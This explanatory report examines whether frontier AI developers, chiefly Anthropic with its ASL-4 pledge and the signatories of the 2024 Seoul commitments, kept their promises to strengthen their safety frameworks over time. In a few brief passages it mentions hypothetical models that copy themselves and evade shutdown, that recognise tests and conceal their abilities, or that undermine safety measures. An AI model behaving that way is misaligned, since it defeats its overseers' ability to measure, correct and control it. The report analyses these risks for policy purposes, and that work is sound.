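# Promises to strengthen AI safety frameworks over time: what frontier developers undertook and whether they did it

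## What a progression duty is and why safety frameworks contain them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests them for and what it will do if it finds them. These are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and sixteen companies undertook to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks are mostly voluntary, though the *International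 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

Safety frameworks contain rules for models and also promises about the frameworks themselves. A progression duty, as this report uses the term, is a promise to add to or strengthen a framework or its safeguards by a given date, or before a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a company may promise to define a danger level that it has so far left undefined, or to build a safeguard that it does not yet have.

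### The if-then form

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them.

The primer gives the example of a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success (the primer suggests more than 10 percent), the model has crossed a capability threshold. The company may then release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The company may store the model's weights,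 the numbers that make up the trained model, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not release or keep the model.

Nobody can run a conclusive test of whether a model has crossed this threshold, because the participants would have to make and release real weapons. Developers instead rely on evaluations, most of which test much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it is one.

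Since the tests are approximate, developers try to design them to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2023) undertook to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model's training would have taken without improvements in method. It aimed for tests that would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that falls just short of triggering a test can therefore grow fourfold before the next one and still be within the sixfold margin.

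In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, eleven have security measures for model weights, and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve have safeguards on release and some provision for updating the framework.

### Why the first frameworks had blank rows

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore accepted that it would unavoidably be "building the airplane while flying it" to some extent, because it would have to act on some provisions before anyone could reasonably specify others. When it announced the policy, it added that it would almost certainly need to iterate rapidly and correct course.

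The summary table in Anthropic's 2023 policy leaves the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) undefined. ASL-1, for models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, requires no measures. ASL-2 and ASL-3 each have a description of capabilities and a list of measures. The ASL-4 row contains only a note that Anthropic would define the capabilities and the warning-sign tests before training ASL-3 models, and the row for ASL-5 and above contains an ellipsis.

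Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 might cover models that had become the main source of national security risk in some field, or that could copy themselves and evade shutdown in the real world. But it warned that the final version would probably be very different. Testing would also be difficult, because a model at that level might recognise a test and conceal what it can do. Protecting its weights from governments would probably take new security research and several years of planning.

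Anthropic's solution was a pledge, which it called iterative commitments, to define each level before reaching the one below it. The company's pause rule gave this pledge some force, at least on paper. If a model came close to a level that Anthropic had not yet defined, the company would not resume training until it had written the definition and put the matching security in place.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI, like Anthropic, left work for later. When the Carnegie primer appeared in September 2024, Google DeepMind's framework ended with a list of issues for future versions, and OpenAI had labeled its framework "Beta".

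There is a decent case for waiting to set detailed rules, since a company that fixes them for unfamiliar systems may end up bound to the wrong ones. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Critics have replied that an open-ended scale gives poor warning. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects several of their complaints, including that Anthropic's highest thresholds were still undefined and that frameworks lacked clear mechanisms for regular updates.

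Timing seems the more serious worry. A company that postpones a definition will write it when it has a model close to the threshold, which is when it has the most to lose from a strict definition. Postponing also leaves less time to prepare. If ASL-4 security really needs years of planning, a definition written just before the first ASL-3 model comes late. Anthropic recognized this and published its early sketch partly so that preparations could begin.

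### The four parts of a duty

A progression duty has a trigger, a deliverable, a strength and a judge. The trigger is the date or event that makes the duty due. The deliverable is what the company owes at that point, whether a definition, an evaluation, a safeguard or a published text. The strength depends on the verb, since "will" binds a company more tightly than "aims to", and "may" hardly binds it at all. The judge is whoever decides whether the company has delivered.

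METR's collection of update clauses shows how much the wording varied among the frameworks in force in December 2025.

| Company | What it undertook | Trigger | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Update the framework | At least once a year, or sooner on reasonable grounds to think it inadequate | Will |
| OpenAI | Review the framework and potentially update it | At least once a year | Will review; updating is optional |
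| Microsoft | Discuss how the framework may need to improve | Every six months | Will |
| Amazon | Revisit the framework and update it as necessary | At least once a year, and on significant technological developments | Will |
| G42 | Define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards | When a model reaches the existing threshold | Will |
| xAI | Publish updates to the framework | No date | Intends to |

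Calendar triggers, such as OpenAI's yearly review, are the easiest to check because anyone can tell when a year has passed. However, a model can gain a dangerous ability a month after the annual review. G42's trigger depends on the dangerous capability itself, but it works only if someone measures that capability and publishes the result. Usually, the company that owes the deliverable is also the one that does this.

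When a duty is triggered by an event, outsiders can tell that it has fallen due if they can see the event. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-2 security measures once RAND, a research organisation, had published a forthcoming report on protecting model weights, which RAND did in May 2024. It is harder for outsiders to tell when Google DeepMind has "reasonable grounds", because that depends on what people inside the company believe.

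The companies mostly assess their own compliance. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to report each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, and to note any deficiencies. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to its framework. G42 went further by providing for an annual external review. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had set a higher standard, under which key stakeholders should be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, or notice if it was not.

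A promise can lack some of these parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a later version of Anthropic's policy, which lists capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic undertook to assess them continually, "with the goal of" settling thresholds and safeguards in a future version. It held back because, by the time models had these capabilities, their use in defence might have made the extra protection unnecessary. Anthropic has a firm duty to carry out the assessment, with no end date, but setting the thresholds is only a goal.

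### Reviewing, strengthening and not weakening

A company that promises only to review its framework has no duty to change it. OpenAI could review its framework each year, change nothing and still keep its promise. A review can even lead to looser rules. Microsoft acknowledged that scientific advances might make some existing requirements unnecessary, and Magic, a small developer of coding models, wrote that it might raise its danger threshold over time, so that its precautions would start at a higher level of ability. Google DeepMind promised to update its framework each year, but the new version need not be stricter. Of the six companies in the table, only G42 committed to something clearly stronger.

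A non-regression duty is a promise not to weaken what is already in force, and a company can keep it indefinitely by changing nothing. Anthropic's 2023 policy contains a narrow one. The company allowed that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it ruled out counting information that had spread through other companies' language models, to prevent a race to the bottom. The policy also has an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe, in which Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions.

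A developer could keep a progression duty while breaking a non-regression duty, for example by defining a new top level on schedule but weakening the level below it in the same revision.

### One duty, altered a part at a time

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a framework with three defined levels and makes this promise: "By 30 June 2027 we will publish a definition of Level 4 for cyberattacks, with at least one test that would show a model has reached it. An outside auditor, named in advance, will state publicly whether the text meets this description." On 1 July, anyone can check Larkfield's website to see whether it kept the promise.

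If the same promise instead had the trigger "before we train a Level 4 model", nobody could say when the duty fell due, because Level 4 has no definition until Larkfield writes one. Larkfield could train one model after another and deny each time that it had reached Level 4. Tying the duty to Level 3 avoids this problem because Level 3 is already defined, and Anthropic structured its pledge this way. Outsiders would still depend on Larkfield to publish its Level 3 test results, and they cannot see a training run begin. They can see a public release, so that trigger would be easier to check, though it would come later.

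If the promise kept its date but only required the developer to "further develop our approach to Level 4", a blog post or a meeting would satisfy it, and no outcome would clearly count as failure.

If Larkfield kept the original deliverable but wrote "we aim to publish" instead of "we will publish", an outsider could still see on 1 July that nothing had appeared. But the outsider could not show that Larkfield had broken its word, because Larkfield may well have intended to publish. Writing "we may publish" would not commit Larkfield to anything.

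In the last variation, the duty says "will" again, but Larkfield's own safety officer replaces the auditor and reports privately to the board. Little is lost for this duty, because anyone can read the published definition and see whether it includes a test. The loss would be large if Larkfield had promised security strong enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing its weights, because outsiders cannot inspect that security and the findings of whoever judges compliance would be nearly all the evidence.

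The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) recommended describing thresholds with observations specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them (quoted in Pistillo). This standard is also useful for progression duties, although observers outside the company seldom have the same information as those inside it.

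### Five outcomes

Companies do not reliably keep voluntary promises about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, cites research that found an inconsistent record, best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. For progression duties, five labels cover what can happen:

- Kept: the company delivered by the time the duty fell due. The evidence is a dated copy of the deliverable, or a credible account of it, and a known date for the trigger.
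- Kept late: the company delivered after the duty fell due. This takes the same two dates, in the wrong order.
- Replaced before it fell due: the company substituted a different undertaking while it still had time to deliver. The evidence is the old and new versions of the framework, with proof that the trigger had not yet occurred.
- Dropped: the company removed the duty without a comparable successor, or let the trigger pass and never delivered. The evidence is the later versions of the framework and a search that finds no deliverable.
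- Cannot be judged from public evidence: the trigger, the deliverable or its quality is visible only inside the company, or the wording is too loose for any fact to settle the matter. The evidence is the text of the duty and the particular fact that is missing.

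## Anthropic's pledge to define the next safety level before reaching the current one

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It released its first model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. By then it had revised the policy three times and withdrawn the promise. Whether Anthropic kept the promise depends on which version of the policy it is judged by and on what "define ASL-4" originally meant.

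### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic stated the pledge in several places, and the wordings differ in what they cover and when they fall due.

In the shortest version of the pledge, in the framework's overview, Anthropic said it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It did not explain there whether a definition would include the dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, the safeguards, or all of these. A footnote elsewhere in the policy suggests that a definition should include safeguards. In it, Anthropic explained that a label such as ASL-3 refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and that "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose capabilities call for those measures.

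The list of initial commitments is narrower and more precise. In it, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 *evaluations* before it first trained ASL-3 models, which it took to mean before it continued training past the point at which its ASL-3 evaluations were triggered. Designing a test for a capability requires describing that capability, so this wording indirectly covers capabilities too, but it does not cover safeguards.

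Anthropic repeated the pledge among its conditions for training ASL-3 models, most of which concern security. Before the same point in training as the security conditions, it would develop "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". This condition makes sense because ASL-4 is the next danger once a company has an ASL-3 model, and the company cannot tell when to stop without a test for it.

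The strictest wording is in the pause rule, which applied when a model came close to the next level. Before resuming training, Anthropic needed working containment measures, the precautions required merely to possess such a model, not just a description of them. But the rule took effect later than the rest of the pledge. If a model trained under ASL-2 came close to ASL-3, which Anthropic had already defined, training could resume once ASL-3 security was in place. The rule would have required ASL-4 security only when a later model came close to ASL-4.

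When Anthropic announced the policy, it said it had not yet written its ASL-4 measures and committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. This is the clearest promise about safeguards, and it went further than the numbered commitments in the policy itself, under which only capabilities and evaluations were due by then.

None of these wordings set a minimum standard for the definition. Anthropic's 2023 treatment of ASL-3 gives some idea of what a reader could have expected, though its level of detail varied by risk. For autonomy, Anthropic published five sample tasks, of a kind that should take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, each with a budget of roughly $1,000, and it triggered ASL-3 if it passed half of the tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic published no test, only a plan to work out who might attack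 and how, then which capabilities would make such attacks more likely, and finally how to measure those capabilities. An ASL-4 definition modeled on the autonomy tasks would have constrained Anthropic more than one modeled on the biology plan, which could have contained only intentions.

Anthropic also sketched ASL-4 in the same document, but only as speculation, so the sketch does not count as the promised definition. It is useful mainly for comparison with what came later. Its criteria included model weights that would massively boost a malicious AI development programme, and a model that could cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards. The suggested safeguards went well beyond security. Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures, automatically monitor all use inside and outside the company, and have external auditors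 help verify these measures.

### October 2024: thresholds and safeguards come apart

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, narrowed the term "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, which guards against misuse, and the ASL-3 security standard, which guards against theft. A model that could automate AI research needed at least ASL-3 security.

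This version omits the 2023 wordings of the pledge. Instead, Anthropic promised to add the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. It wrote that it was already working on them, though the update might not cover every risk. It also said it would test any model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold against the forthcoming ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it.

This promise was weaker because the deadline had moved from training to deployment, so Anthropic could finish training a model before writing the thresholds. The promise also left out the evaluations. Anthropic had stopped writing its tests into the policy and would instead gather evidence on each model and argue that the model was far enough below the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

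Anthropic also changed one of the events that could have triggered the original pledge. Under the 2023 version, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 measures. In version 2.0, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours became a "checkpoint", which would prompt further testing and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities did not warrant ASL-3. That may well be right, but the change meant that a model could now pass the old autonomy test without making the ASL-4 definition due.

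The changelog at the back of version 2.0 describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable, and the fate of the pledge is not among them. On the same day, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the old policy and admitted to several lapses. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It was therefore willing to report even a three-day departure from the 2023 text for the period when that text was in force.

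### March 2025: the pledge is withdrawn

Anthropic explicitly withdrew the pledge in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025. In the changelog, under "Iterative Commitment", it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. N is the level a model has reached, so the 2023 pledge is the case where N is 3. Anthropic instead made a general commitment to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

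Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. This justifies part of the change. Dangerous capabilities develop at different rates, so a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards for biology may be far from any threshold in AI research, and it is then unclear what "the next level" is. But Anthropic could still have promised, without grouping thresholds into levels, to define the next threshold in each field and the tests for it before a model reached the current one.

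The replacement commitment is slightly stronger in the body of the policy than in the changelog. While upgrading a model's safeguards, Anthropic would add to the policy any further thresholds for which those safeguards would be insufficient, and would check that the model was sufficiently far below them. This wording allows for the possibility that there are no such thresholds.

Anthropic also set a new deadline for describing the safeguards for each threshold: as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. According to its 2023 announcement, descriptions of the ASL-4 safeguards were due before any model reached ASL-3, but version 2.1 moved that deadline to before any model reached a threshold that called for ASL-4. This shortened the guaranteed warning time by one level, which seems to me the most important practical difference between the old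 and new promises.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge in March 2025, which is odd because its wording had been missing from the policy since the previous October. Most likely, people at the company still considered the pledge in force, or expected readers to. The company's changelog dates the end of the pledge to version 2.1.

Readers of Anthropic's website could easily have missed that the company withdrew its earlier commitment. In the site's version history, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds, but not the withdrawal.

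### What version 2.1 defined

In the same revision, Anthropic set thresholds beyond those that ASL-3 safeguards could handle, as it had promised in October. It added one for CBRN weapons and split the existing threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) in two.

| Threshold | Capability | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | Anthropic expects to require the ASL-4 deployment and security standards, with details to follow |
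| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, plus an affirmative case about the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of AI scaling | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably an affirmative case |

An appendix defines two of these more precisely. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

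Anthropic defined the AI R&D-5 threshold in terms of effective compute. It estimated that the effective compute of frontier models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of annual gains of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. The threshold is two years of such growth, actual or projected, within a single year. That is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic gives as roughly 1,000-fold.

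These definitions of dangerous capability are better than those in the 2023 sketch, but they do not include tests or pass marks. The numbering is misleading, because AI R&D-4 does not call for ASL-4. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's whole job would need only ASL-3 security and the affirmative case. Anthropic's 2023 sketch listed such a case among the possible ASL-4 safeguards. It also included external audits, which are not among the safeguards in the 2025 table.

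Anthropic had described which capabilities would require the ASL-4 standard, but version 2.1 contains little about the standard itself except that its security part would protect against theft of model weights by state-level adversaries. By comparison, the ASL-3 deployment standard has seven criteria, including red-teaming and the rapid repair of any breach. The ASL-3 security standard has four, with lists of controls and an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of employees would have to work on security or closely related tasks. The glossary has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but not for ASL-4.

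### May 2025: Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2, also published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May and has the same table of thresholds. Anthropic recorded one change. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threat at CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this access more likely to come through a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than through a stolen copy. The change narrowed an existing standard eight days before the first release under it. This concerns non-regression and does not affect the ASL-4 pledge.

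On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It was the first Anthropic model to trigger them, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day by the online publication Obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had told TIME that in internal tests the model did better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. He said a user could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The new protections included classifiers that screen user inputs and model outputs for dangerous weapons content, better detection of jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

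Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action". It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not clearly rule that out. Its policy required the protections in either case, because Anthropic had undertaken to treat a model as over a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out a need for the ASL-4 standard.

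I think the 2023 pledge fell due even though Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution. The 2023 list of commitments sets the deadline at the point when ASL-3 evaluations trigger, and Anthropic designed those evaluations to trigger before a model was dangerous. A model that the company cannot clear is roughly the case they were meant to catch. The argument that a precaution doesn't count as reaching ASL-3 is stronger under the pledge's short wording, "by the time we reach ASL-3", which doesn't mention evaluations.

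It is less clear when the tests first gave this result. Anthropic published version 2.1 only 52 days before it released Opus 4, so it may already have been well into training the model, or past the point at which an ASL-3 evaluation would have triggered. If so, it published even the capability definitions too late by the 2023 standard, though before the release. Outsiders can't settle this without the dates of the training run and the tests.

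### The criticism and Anthropic's replies

Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released a model it treated as ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, contrary to its 2023 promise. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of quietly walking back the commitment less than two months earlier, and said this showed that nobody could trust its commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests. He later retracted this and apologised after being told that the policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds.

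Anthropic first replied to Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined ASLs as increasingly stringent sets of safety measures. The revision did change the definition, but this makes the gap more obvious, because a policy that leaves the ASL-4 measures to a future update has not defined ASL-4. The revision also did not explicitly withdraw the pledge.

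After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, which is a good answer to any claim that it had defined nothing. Obsolete replied that the original commitment had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy lacked. Anthropic said it had tested Opus 4 for both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 before release and had described the tests in the system card, the model's technical report. So ASL-4 evaluations existed in some form by 22 May. But Anthropic had promised to define them before it trained the model, and a report released with the finished model cannot show that it did.

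Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete still had doubts about the Trust. TIME had reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total. Anthropic had not answered a follow-up question about this by publication.

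Anthropic can point to its board process in reply to the charge that it changes its policy on a whim. The process has less bearing on whether Anthropic kept the pledge, because a board can properly approve the removal of a promise. Knowing that the directors had voted would not help an outsider who had relied on seeing an ASL-4 standard before the first ASL-3 model.

The charge that Anthropic made the change quietly is about half right. Obsolete amended its article to say that a document linked from Anthropic's version history discusses the change, although the main page does not flag it. The article is also milder than its title. Obsolete wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following through on most of its commitments, and that a company may reasonably revise a framework in light of new information. It asked for a clear line between clarifying a detail and breaking a commitment, and for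 more prominent notice of any change important enough to go to the Trust.

### The pledge judged by each text

The table takes each 2023 wording and applies first the original text and then the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.

| 2023 wording | Covers | By the 2023 text | By the text of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reaches ASL-3 | Unspecified, but probably safeguards as well as capabilities | Dropped: it published capability thresholds but no ASL-4 standard | Kept: thresholds beyond ASL-3 were in the policy |
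| Define ASL-4 evaluations before first training ASL-3 models | Evaluations | Cannot be judged: tests existed by release, but their date is not public | No duty: withdrawn in version 2.1 |
| Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign protocols before first training ASL-3 models | Capabilities and evaluations | Cannot be judged: the thresholds came before release, but perhaps after the deadline | Kept for capabilities; no duty to publish protocols |
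| Near the next level, do not resume training until it is defined and contained | Definition and working safeguards | Not yet due for ASL-4, if Anthropic was right to rule it out | Not yet due: safeguards owed before a model reaches the threshold |
| Write ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3 (announcement) | Safeguards | Dropped: never written | Not yet due, for the same reason |

Anthropic broke no promises under the May 2025 text. Under the 2023 text, it did not keep its promise to write the ASL-4 measures or, on the more natural reading, its promise to define ASL-4. If "define ASL-4" means defining only the capabilities, Anthropic kept that promise, though possibly late. The evidence doesn't settle whether it kept its promises about evaluations.

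The text matters so much because the dispute is mostly about safeguards. By the time of release, Anthropic had defined the capabilities and run some tests, but it had not described ASL-4 protection, and it had moved the deadline for doing so. A company that revises a promise shortly before it is due will also tend, even in good faith, to write one it can meet, because by then it knows better what it will have ready.

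### Which version should count

The case for judging Anthropic by the version of its policy in force is partly that it never presented the policy as fixed. In 2023 it wrote that the policy would evolve, set out a process for changing it, and predicted that it would amend the evaluation protocol, so readers knew from the start that the wording might change. Holding a company to its original wording forever would also penalise it for learning. For instance, Anthropic decided that its original autonomy test was a poor reason to require ASL-3, and it would be strange to count that decision against it. If old promises can never lapse, companies will make fewer or vaguer ones.

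Another argument is that Anthropic fulfilled a good part of the pledge's purpose. Its stated aim in 2023 was to always have guardrails for its next model without having to define every level at the outset. When it released Opus 4, it had described the next dangerous capabilities and was required to check for them.

The argument for judging Anthropic by the 2023 text is that the pledge was supposed to bind the company when it had a valuable model near ASL-3 and a strong interest in moving on. If Anthropic can rewrite the pledge before then, the pledge does not constrain it in the one situation it was made for. Suppose that in May 2027 Larkfield, the fictional developer of the previous section, moves its deadline from June 2027 to the end of 2028. It breaks no rule that is in force, and it could keep postponing the deadline in the same way without ever defining Level 4.

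The 2023 policy gives this side some support. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new ASL or slightly modifying the evaluations, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Someone reading those passages in 2023 would have expected the next revisions to fill in the ASL-4 row, not to remove the duty to fill it in. Still, Anthropic wrote only that it expected most changes to be small and did not promise that all of them would be.

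A possible compromise is to apply whichever version was in force when the trigger occurred. This is fair to companies that revise their rules well in advance, and it stops them from escaping a duty that is already due. For Opus 4, it mostly favours Anthropic. If the ASL-3 evaluations triggered after 31 March 2025, version 2.1 applies, which no longer contained the pledge. If they triggered in the months before that, version 2.0 applies, which required Anthropic to set ASL-4 thresholds before deployment, and it did. In March 2025, however, Anthropic treated the older pledge as something it still had to withdraw. If the pledge was still binding that winter, and the evaluations triggered then, Anthropic missed the deadline before it changed the rule.

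The compromise also has a weakness, because the company decides both when to revise the policy and when to run the evaluation, and it may publish only the date of the revision.

I think the right label for the pledge as a whole is "replaced", though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that this happened before the pledge fell due. Calling it "kept" would credit Anthropic with a safeguards definition that does not exist, while calling it simply "broken" would ignore a published withdrawal and a smaller but real substitute. The old text is still the better measure of how much protection the public lost through the change, even if it no longer bound the company.

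### What became of ASL-4

Anthropic did not publish an ASL-4 standard in the nine months after Opus 4 either. Meanwhile, its models were approaching one of the new thresholds, AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

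Two weeks later Anthropic gave up on defining higher levels. In an appendix to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, the company explains that it still uses the term "ASL" for the safeguards it applies to existing models. For future capabilities, it had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to set out what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems, and which attackers that argument should cover. This extends Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety measures written too far ahead would not last, and it removes the need for an ASL-4 row.

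Version 3.0 replaces the levels with a table of four thresholds, with one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations because it did not want to stop while less careful competitors continued.

The row on novel chemical and biological weapons shows how this changed the safeguards once meant for ASL-4. It concerns models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, so it largely overlaps with CBRN-4. In 2025 Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 deployment and security standards. In 2026 its own plan was to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. The industry column includes security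 against well-resourced attackers, which is roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights.

Anthropic treated AI R&D-5 similarly. It kept the measure, two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year, as its threshold for automated research. It replaced the minimum requirement of ASL-4 security with a plan for ambitious security research projects, part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and RAND's fourth level again became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic clarified the automated research threshold in version 3.1 (April 2026) and revised the one for novel weapons in version 3.3 (May 2026). Its summaries of those versions do not mention a new ASL.

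## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the duty to keep improving

Anthropic wrote its ASL-4 pledge itself and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. In May 2024 it also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no single company can edit. The governments of the UK and South Korea announced these commitments on 21 May, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, with sixteen companies signed up. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that four more had joined shortly before the follow-up summit in Paris: the chip maker NVIDIA, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

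All twenty companies made the same promises under the Seoul commitments. One promise had a deadline, which eleven companies met. The other promises, including one to keep investing in better safety methods, have no deadline.

### The promise with a date

The signatories promised to develop their most advanced models responsibly and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". Each framework was due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the original signatories had almost nine months to publish one.

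This duty is easy to check because what triggers it and what companies must produce are both public. Signatories' frameworks are also to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the thresholds were chosen, and give specific examples. They are to describe how signatories would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

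The UK government wrote in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that companies would define and release their thresholds "ahead of" the summit, while the deadline in the signed text is "by" the summit. The difference matters only for xAI and Cohere, which published during the summit.

### The promises without one

Paragraph V, the main clause on improvement, commits signatories to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement" the four paragraphs before it, which cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, choosing mitigations and planning for a breach. They will also contribute to emerging best practice, standards and science, and take them into account. Paragraph VI commits them to adhere to all five paragraphs, partly by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks".

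Before their numbered paragraphs, the Seoul commitments state that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The companies promise to be open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates".

| Promise | When it falls due | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | By the Paris summit | The document and its date |
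| Give public updates, with reasons, when an approach changes | At each change | The update, provided the change itself is visible |
| Continually invest in the ability to assess and mitigate risk | Always | Published research and test results, but not the effort behind them |
| Identify additional mitigations as needed | When risks might otherwise reach a threshold | New safeguards, but not whether the company needed them sooner |
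| Continuously review internal governance | Always | Only what the company announces |
| Be publicly transparent about implementation | Always, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets | Whatever the company publishes |

No clause obliges a signatory to revise its safety framework or make it stricter. Paragraph V is about a company's ability to manage risk, which the company can improve without changing its published framework. The "governance frameworks" in paragraph VI are most naturally read as the company's internal arrangements for accountability, so reviewing them continuously is not the same as reviewing the safety framework.

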